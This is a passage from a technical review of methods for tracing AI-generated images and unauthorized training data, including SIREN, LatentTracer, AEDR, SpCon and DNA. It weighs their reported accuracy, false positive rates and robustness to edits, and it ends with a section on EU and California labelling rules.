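It is also unclear whether the classifiers can tell one warp from another, because Wang and colleagues report no test on models trained with a different warp. A classifier that reacts to warping in general would give the used and unused warps similar scores, so comparing them would prove nothing. This is already a concern for DIAGNOSIS as published, because two artists who both use it might each get a positive result for a model trained only on the other's work. Wang and colleagues also found that Instagram filters work as signal functions, but a filter anyone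 can apply would be poor evidence of whose pictures a model was trained on.

### SIREN and later dataset watermarks

Li and colleagues, including Zhenting Wang, tested how much the triggered version depends on its captions. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on four coated datasets, first with the DIAGNOSIS captions and then with captions written by BLIP, an image-captioning model. The share of flagged images fell from 92–100% with the DIAGNOSIS captions to 4–15% with the BLIP captions, which was not significantly different from the share for an innocent model.

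The unconditional version of DIAGNOSIS did well in the researchers' tests on Pokémon and celebrity faces but much worse on paintings and landscapes. They suggest that a pretrained model treats slightly bent outlines as a feature of a cartoon character or a face but ignores them in a painting. If so, DIAGNOSIS is least reliable on the kind of work the illustrator wants to protect.

Their own method, SIREN, gives the model a reason to learn the coating. For a picture *x* with caption *c*, SIREN looks for a faint alteration δ that makes

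L(x, c) − L(x + δ, c)

as large as possible, where *L* is the noise-prediction error that diffusion models are trained to minimize. A coating that lowers this error makes the picture fit its caption better from the model's point of view. On a photograph of a dog, for example, it adds faint features that the model associates with dogs.

SIREN also replaces the two-way classifier with one that draws a tight boundary around coated images and treats everything outside it as uncoated. This version produced no false positives on the everyday photographs that the two-way classifier had failed on. To decide whether a suspect model was trained on protected images, SIREN compares the scores of 30 of its images with those of 30 from an innocent model, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples come from the same distribution.

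Li and colleagues report detection rates of nearly 100% on all four datasets, at a nominal false positive rate of one in a billion. SIREN also detected models trained through two commercial services, Replicate and Scenario, whose training methods the researchers did not know. When only 1% of the Pokémon training pictures were coated, it still detected 94.2% of cases at a nominal false positive rate of one in 10,000.

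The one-in-a-billion figure comes from the formula, and no experiment of this size could confirm it. The formula also assumes that an innocent suspect would produce the same scores as the innocent model used for comparison. Li and colleagues tried three comparison models and found false positive rates mostly below the nominal level, which supports the assumption for those models.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) got very different results in an outside comparison, *Evaluating Dataset Watermarking for Fine-tuning Traceability of Customized Diffusion Models*, which tested four methods on faces, Pokémon and paintings. They report that DIAGNOSIS's accuracy ranged from 18% to 98%, depending on the dataset and the fine-tuning method. SIREN's stayed between 51% and 58%, which they equate with guessing, while that of DiffusionShield, another dataset watermark, was close to 100% throughout.

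Every DIAGNOSIS result is a multiple of 2%, so "accuracy" probably means the share of 50 images that the classifier flagged. If so, even 18% would exceed the 13.1% threshold, and the decision rule would have detected the unauthorized training. The benchmark gives no rates for models that weren't trained on protected images, so it can't show whether any of the four methods would produce false positives. Each model was also trained on only 10 pictures, far fewer than in most of the original experiments. Still, the results suggest that SIREN's near-perfect record depends on conditions that an artist can't control.

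Other researchers have focused on owners who license captioned datasets. In *Detecting Dataset Abuse in Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024), Wang, Zhu and colleagues link watermarked images to particular words in the captions and give each customer a different set of words. If a model is trained on a leaked copy, the owner can identify the customer who leaked it by finding which words bring out the watermark. The method modifies only about 2% of the data but, like the triggered version of DIAGNOSIS, depends on the captions.

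Later work also reports that a determined infringer can remove the signals these methods rely on, so a negative result doesn't clear a model.

### Pictures that are already online

None of these methods can protect pictures that the owner has already released uncoated. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, an infringer can train on the old copies even if the owner coats new ones. This leaves much of most working artists' portfolios unprotected.

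Membership inference is the main alternative. SecMI was the best such method for diffusion models when Wang and colleagues wrote the DIAGNOSIS paper. With white-box access, it was right 66.1% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with presumably about half the time for random guessing.

Newer methods focus on fine-tuned models, which are trained on far fewer pictures and may memorize each one more strongly. *RECOVER*, a paper from ICML 2026, uses the fact that a model fine-tuned on a picture learns to restore it from many levels of noise. The investigator converts the picture into noise, disturbs it, and checks whether the suspect model can still rebuild the picture reliably. Unlike some earlier methods, RECOVER doesn't require a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, though it probably requires white-box access to the suspect model. It outperformed existing methods across a wide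 range of tests.

The objection that Zhang, Das and colleagues raise still applies when detection is more accurate. The owner of an old painting made no random choice before publishing it, so there are no equally likely alternatives to rank it against. A strong result from RECOVER could still give the owner good reason to ask for the developer's training records.

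## 2024 to 2026: traces left by the decoder, and later tests

RONAN was slow on latent diffusion models, and later tests showed it was also unreliable on them. Wang and colleagues introduced LatentTracer in 2024 to fix both problems. With LatentTracer, the company in the example would still search for the closest copy of the advertisement's picture that its model can produce, but the search is narrower and starts from a better point.

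### Searching from the encoder's estimate

The company doesn't know the prompt or the user's settings, but neither changes how the decoder works. LatentTracer therefore ignores everything before the decoder and looks for the latent

a* = argmin_a L(D(a), x)

where *x* is the picture, *D* the decoder and *L* the distance between two images.

RONAN had searched this way on Stable Diffusion 2.0, starting from random numbers. LatentTracer starts from *E*(*x*), the encoder's output for the image. This works because the encoder comes close to reversing the decoder. Wang and colleagues checked this on 100 images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 whose original latents they knew. Random starting points were on average 1.930 away from the original latent, and the encoder's estimates were 0.019 away.

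When Wang and colleagues decoded the encoder's estimate without refining it, the losses for the model's own images overlapped with those for other images. LatentTracer therefore improves the estimate step by step with the decoder's gradients, as RONAN does. If the model made the picture, a latent that reproduces it almost exactly lies close to the estimate, and the loss becomes very small. Otherwise the loss usually levels off at a higher value. Starting from the encoder's estimate cut the search from 400 steps to 100, and the average time per image on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from about 88 seconds to 22.

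LatentTracer sets its threshold the same way RONAN does but leaves out RONAN's correction for images that any model can easily reproduce, an omission that matters in the later tests.

### Results, and what a positive result is worth

Wang and colleagues generated 500 images with each of six models: five versions of Stable Diffusion, and Kandinsky 2.1. LatentTracer distinguished an inspected model's images from another model's with an average accuracy of 93.4%, and from real images found on the web with an accuracy of 97.9%.

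RONAN scored about 50% against other models' images because it accepted nearly every image as the inspected model's. It had scored 91.6% in its own test against DeepFloyd IF. When the inspected model was Stable Diffusion 1.4, RONAN recognized 477 of that model's 500 images but also accepted 485 of 500 from Stable Diffusion 2-base. Wang and colleagues say RONAN has particular trouble when the models have similar architectures.

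On the same pair, LatentTracer recognized 480 of the 500 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and wrongly flagged 53 of the 500 from 2-base. Its accuracy was 92.7%, but that figure applies only when half the images come from the inspected model. Suppose the company scans 10,000 images, of which 1 in 100 came from its own model, and the error rates are the same:

| | From the company's model | From elsewhere |
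|---|---|---|
| Images scanned | 100 | 9,900 |
| Share flagged | 96% | 10.6% |
| Images flagged | 96 | about 1,049 |

Only 96 of about 1,145 flagged images, or roughly 8%, would be the company's own. That share would rise to about a third if all the outside images were real ones like those in the web test, which had a false positive rate of 2%.

The result is more useful for a single picture that the company already suspects. A positive test multiplies the odds by 96/10.6, or about nine. If other evidence had put the chance at 50%, the test would raise it to about 90%.

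The false positive rate also depends on which model the investigator inspects. When the inspected model was Stable Diffusion 2-base, LatentTracer flagged none of the 500 images from version 1.4. LatentTracer wrongly attributed 81 of 500 images from Stable Diffusion XL to version 1.4.

### A natural watermark, with limits

Wang and colleagues conclude that a decoder naturally watermarks every image it produces. This mark is only the decoder's ability to reproduce that image unusually well. The comparison to a watermark is loose, because nobody chose the mark and it carries no message.

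That fact doesn't prove that the model generated the picture. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues encoded and decoded 1,000 real images and treated the results as the model's output. LatentTracer distinguished these copies from the originals with 98.2% accuracy for Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder. A real photograph passed through the autoencoder would therefore usually test positive. If the model is public, anyone could do this deliberately to make a real photograph look generated.

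A more common difficulty is that many models share an autoencoder. For this reason, LatentTracer cannot distinguish Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 1.5, and Wang and colleagues left such pairs out of their tests. Many fine-tuned models have the same problem, because fine-tuning often changes the network that removes noise but not the autoencoder. If the company built its model by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, a positive result would fit thousands of other people's models equally well. A match would be much stronger evidence that the picture came from the company's model, or a stolen copy, if the company had trained its own autoencoder and kept it private.

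### Newer models and the ratio of two reconstructions

The main later tests come from another group, led by Chao Wang at the University of Science and Technology of China. The group ran each test to promote a method of its own, so none is disinterested. But its figures for LatentTracer on the older models closely match the original ones, which suggests that it ran the method properly.

In the AEDR paper, Wang and colleagues compared three methods on eight models. Against other models' images, average accuracy was 50.3% for RONAN, 70.4% for LatentTracer and 95.1% for AEDR. The results by model, which also count real images, show where LatentTracer fails:

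| Inspected model | RONAN | LatentTracer | AEDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 49.4% | 91.4% | 98.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2-base | 52.7% | 96.4% | 99.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 49.9% | 61.7% | 99.7% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 51.5% | 64.0% | 99.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 50.0% | 49.0% | 96.7% |
| FLUX.1 | 52.3% | 52.1% | 96.7% |
| VQ-Diffusion | 49.9% | 54.4% | 90.9% |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | 48.9% | 93.1% | 82.9% |

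Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to very small losses. After LatentTracer's search, the loss is around 10⁻⁴ on the older models and around 10⁻⁵ on FLUX.1, whose stronger autoencoder can reproduce almost any picture from any source. Outside images may still have slightly higher losses than the model's own, but the gap is smaller than the ordinary variation between simple and complicated pictures, so a threshold loose enough to accept the model's own images also accepts nearly all others. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 as the inspected model, LatentTracer wrongly attributed all 500 images from Stable Diffusion XL to it.

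This is probably not the whole explanation. Stable Diffusion 2-base and 2.1 appear to share an autoencoder, yet LatentTracer did far worse on 2.1. Images from 2.1 took nearly three times as long to process, so they were probably larger, and size may also affect the loss.

AEDR does without the search. It passes the picture *x* through the encoder and decoder to get a copy x₁, passes x₁ through again to get x₂, and compares the two losses:

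t = L(x₁, x) / L(x₂, x₁)

An image from the model is already the kind of picture the decoder produces, so both passes change it by about the same small amount and *t* is close to 1. The first pass changes an outside image more, because it turns the image into something the decoder can produce. The second pass has less to change, so *t* is well above 1. If the losses were 0.00003 and 0.00001, the ratio would be 3 even though both are tiny. AEDR also multiplies the ratio by a measure of how uniform the picture is, to correct for complexity.

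AEDR's two passes take about a second or less, compared with 13 to 163 seconds for LatentTracer, and the investigator doesn't need the model's gradients. AEDR did worse than LatentTracer on Kandinsky 2.1, where it wrongly flagged 215 of 500 images from Stable Diffusion 2.1. Kandinsky's autoencoder replaces each part of a latent with the nearest entry in a fixed list, and Wang and colleagues blame the rounding error this introduces for the worse result.

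### Edited and shared pictures

The picture in the advertisement has probably been resized, cropped or compressed since the model made it. LatentTracer's developers tested some edits, but only when distinguishing Stable Diffusion 2-base images from 1.5 images, one of the easiest pairs. Accuracy fell from about 98% to 95.2% with light JPEG compression (quality 90), 89.3% with heavy compression (quality 50) and 78.4% with the strongest blur.

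In *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduced a method called SpCon and ran a much broader test, on seven models. They report AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random image from the model above a random image from another source; guessing gives 0.5. On unedited images, LatentTracer scored 0.998 on the two older Stable Diffusion models and between 0.54 and 0.77 on the other five. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a badly chosen cutoff doesn't fully explain LatentTracer's poor performance on newer models.

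Averages over all seven models were lower still after editing:

| Edit | LatentTracer | AEDR | SpCon, best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Strong blur | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Each side shrunk to five eighths | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Rotation by 8 degrees | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mirroring | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Crop to three quarters of each side | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.83 |

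Mirroring does a lot of damage even though it only moves pixels without changing their values, so the decoder's trace evidently depends on the picture's orientation.

SpCon makes the same two passes as AEDR but keeps more detail about what changes. It splits the change on each pass by color channel (red, green and blue) and into 16 frequency bands, which run from broad shapes to fine texture. For each of the 48 combinations it computes

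z = log e₁ − log e₂

where e₁ and e₂ are the amounts of change on the first and second pass. Suppose an edit halves both amounts in the finest band. The value of *z* for that band stays the same. AEDR's single ratio would shift, because it adds up all the bands before dividing and the finest band now counts for less.

SpCon scores a picture by comparing its 48 values with those of reference images, both unedited and after six common edits. The simplest version needs 100 reference images from the inspected model. The best version, shown in the table, also needs images from each competing source in the test, and the company may not be able to list those sources.

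Wang and colleagues also sent images through Telegram, WeChat and Facebook and downloaded them again. LatentTracer's average precision, which summarizes the share of flagged images that are correct across all thresholds, was 0.214, compared with 0.125 for guessing. At a false positive rate of 1%, it recognized 2.3% of a model's images. AEDR recognized 23.7%, and SpCon recognized between 25.8% and 71.1%, depending on the reference images.

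With a threshold fixed in advance, the best version of SpCon recognized 66% of the platform images and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the others. In the company's scan of 10,000 images, about half of the flagged images would be the company's own. This is a large improvement on 8%, but still not enough to accuse anyone without other evidence.

Combinations of edits remain a problem. The best version's AUROC fell to 0.86 after two edits in a row and to 0.64 after three, such as adding noise, shrinking and compressing. Many pictures online have been edited at least that much.

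### Telling related models apart

SpCon doesn't remove the shared-autoencoder limit. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Large, whose autoencoders are identical, its best version had an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than guessing.

*DNA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gets around the limit by also testing the network that removes noise. The method first uses AEDR to find the family of models that share an autoencoder. It then adds noise to the picture's latent and has each model in the family predict that noise, guided by a machine-written caption. The models were trained on this task, and the one that made the picture should have the lowest error. For newer models such as FLUX, which learn a slightly different target, the method tests predictions of that target.

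The test covered 24 models in six families. DNA identified the right model for 89.1% of their images, compared with 6.5% for LatentTracer. The scoring was strict for LatentTracer, which had to accept the right family and reject the other five before it could choose a model. Even so, it identified the right family for only 23.9% of images, compared with 92.3% for DNA. When the family was already known, DNA identified the right version among Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.5 for 95.1% of images.

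The company could use DNA to compare its fine-tuned model with the public original if it can run both. But DNA requires the true source within the family to be on the list. If a hobbyist's unpublished fine-tune made the picture, DNA could wrongly attribute it to one of the listed models.

### Watermarks, signed metadata and the law

All these methods are passive, meaning they work on images nobody marked. When a generator's owner cooperates, marking is usually a better way to establish an image's origin. Signed metadata records that origin in the file, with a digital signature that reveals tampering. It can identify the source directly and doesn't depend on a decoder's traces, but it is lost when someone takes a screenshot or a platform strips it out. A watermark is part of the picture and can survive both, although attackers may remove or forge it.

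Watermarks can also affect image quality. Wang and colleagues measured how closely images marked by five methods resembled the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical, and found scores from 0.86 to 0.97. They gave LatentTracer a 1 because it doesn't alter the image. The comparison doesn't cover how reliably each method identifies an image, which matters more to the company.

The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated content in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial, according to *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. A voluntary code drawn up by independent experts sets out how to comply. Companies that sign it agree to mark content in several layers, including digitally signed metadata. The European Commission's press release *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling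 AI-generated content* (June 2026) said the Act's transparency duties, which include clear labels on deepfakes, would apply from 2 August 2026.

Wang and colleagues write in the SpCon paper that the October 2025 version of California's AI Transparency Act makes provenance a legal obligation and requires the providers it covers to offer publicly accessible detection tools.

Passive attribution can't satisfy the European marking duty, because it adds no mark, but it could help a provider recognize its own images after the marks are gone. A provider might also build it into a public detection tool of the kind California requires. However, the tool would miss many edited images and could wrongly attribute images to the provider when they came from other models with the same autoencoder. Passive attribution is therefore a supplement under both laws, and is more useful against people who ignore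 such rules.
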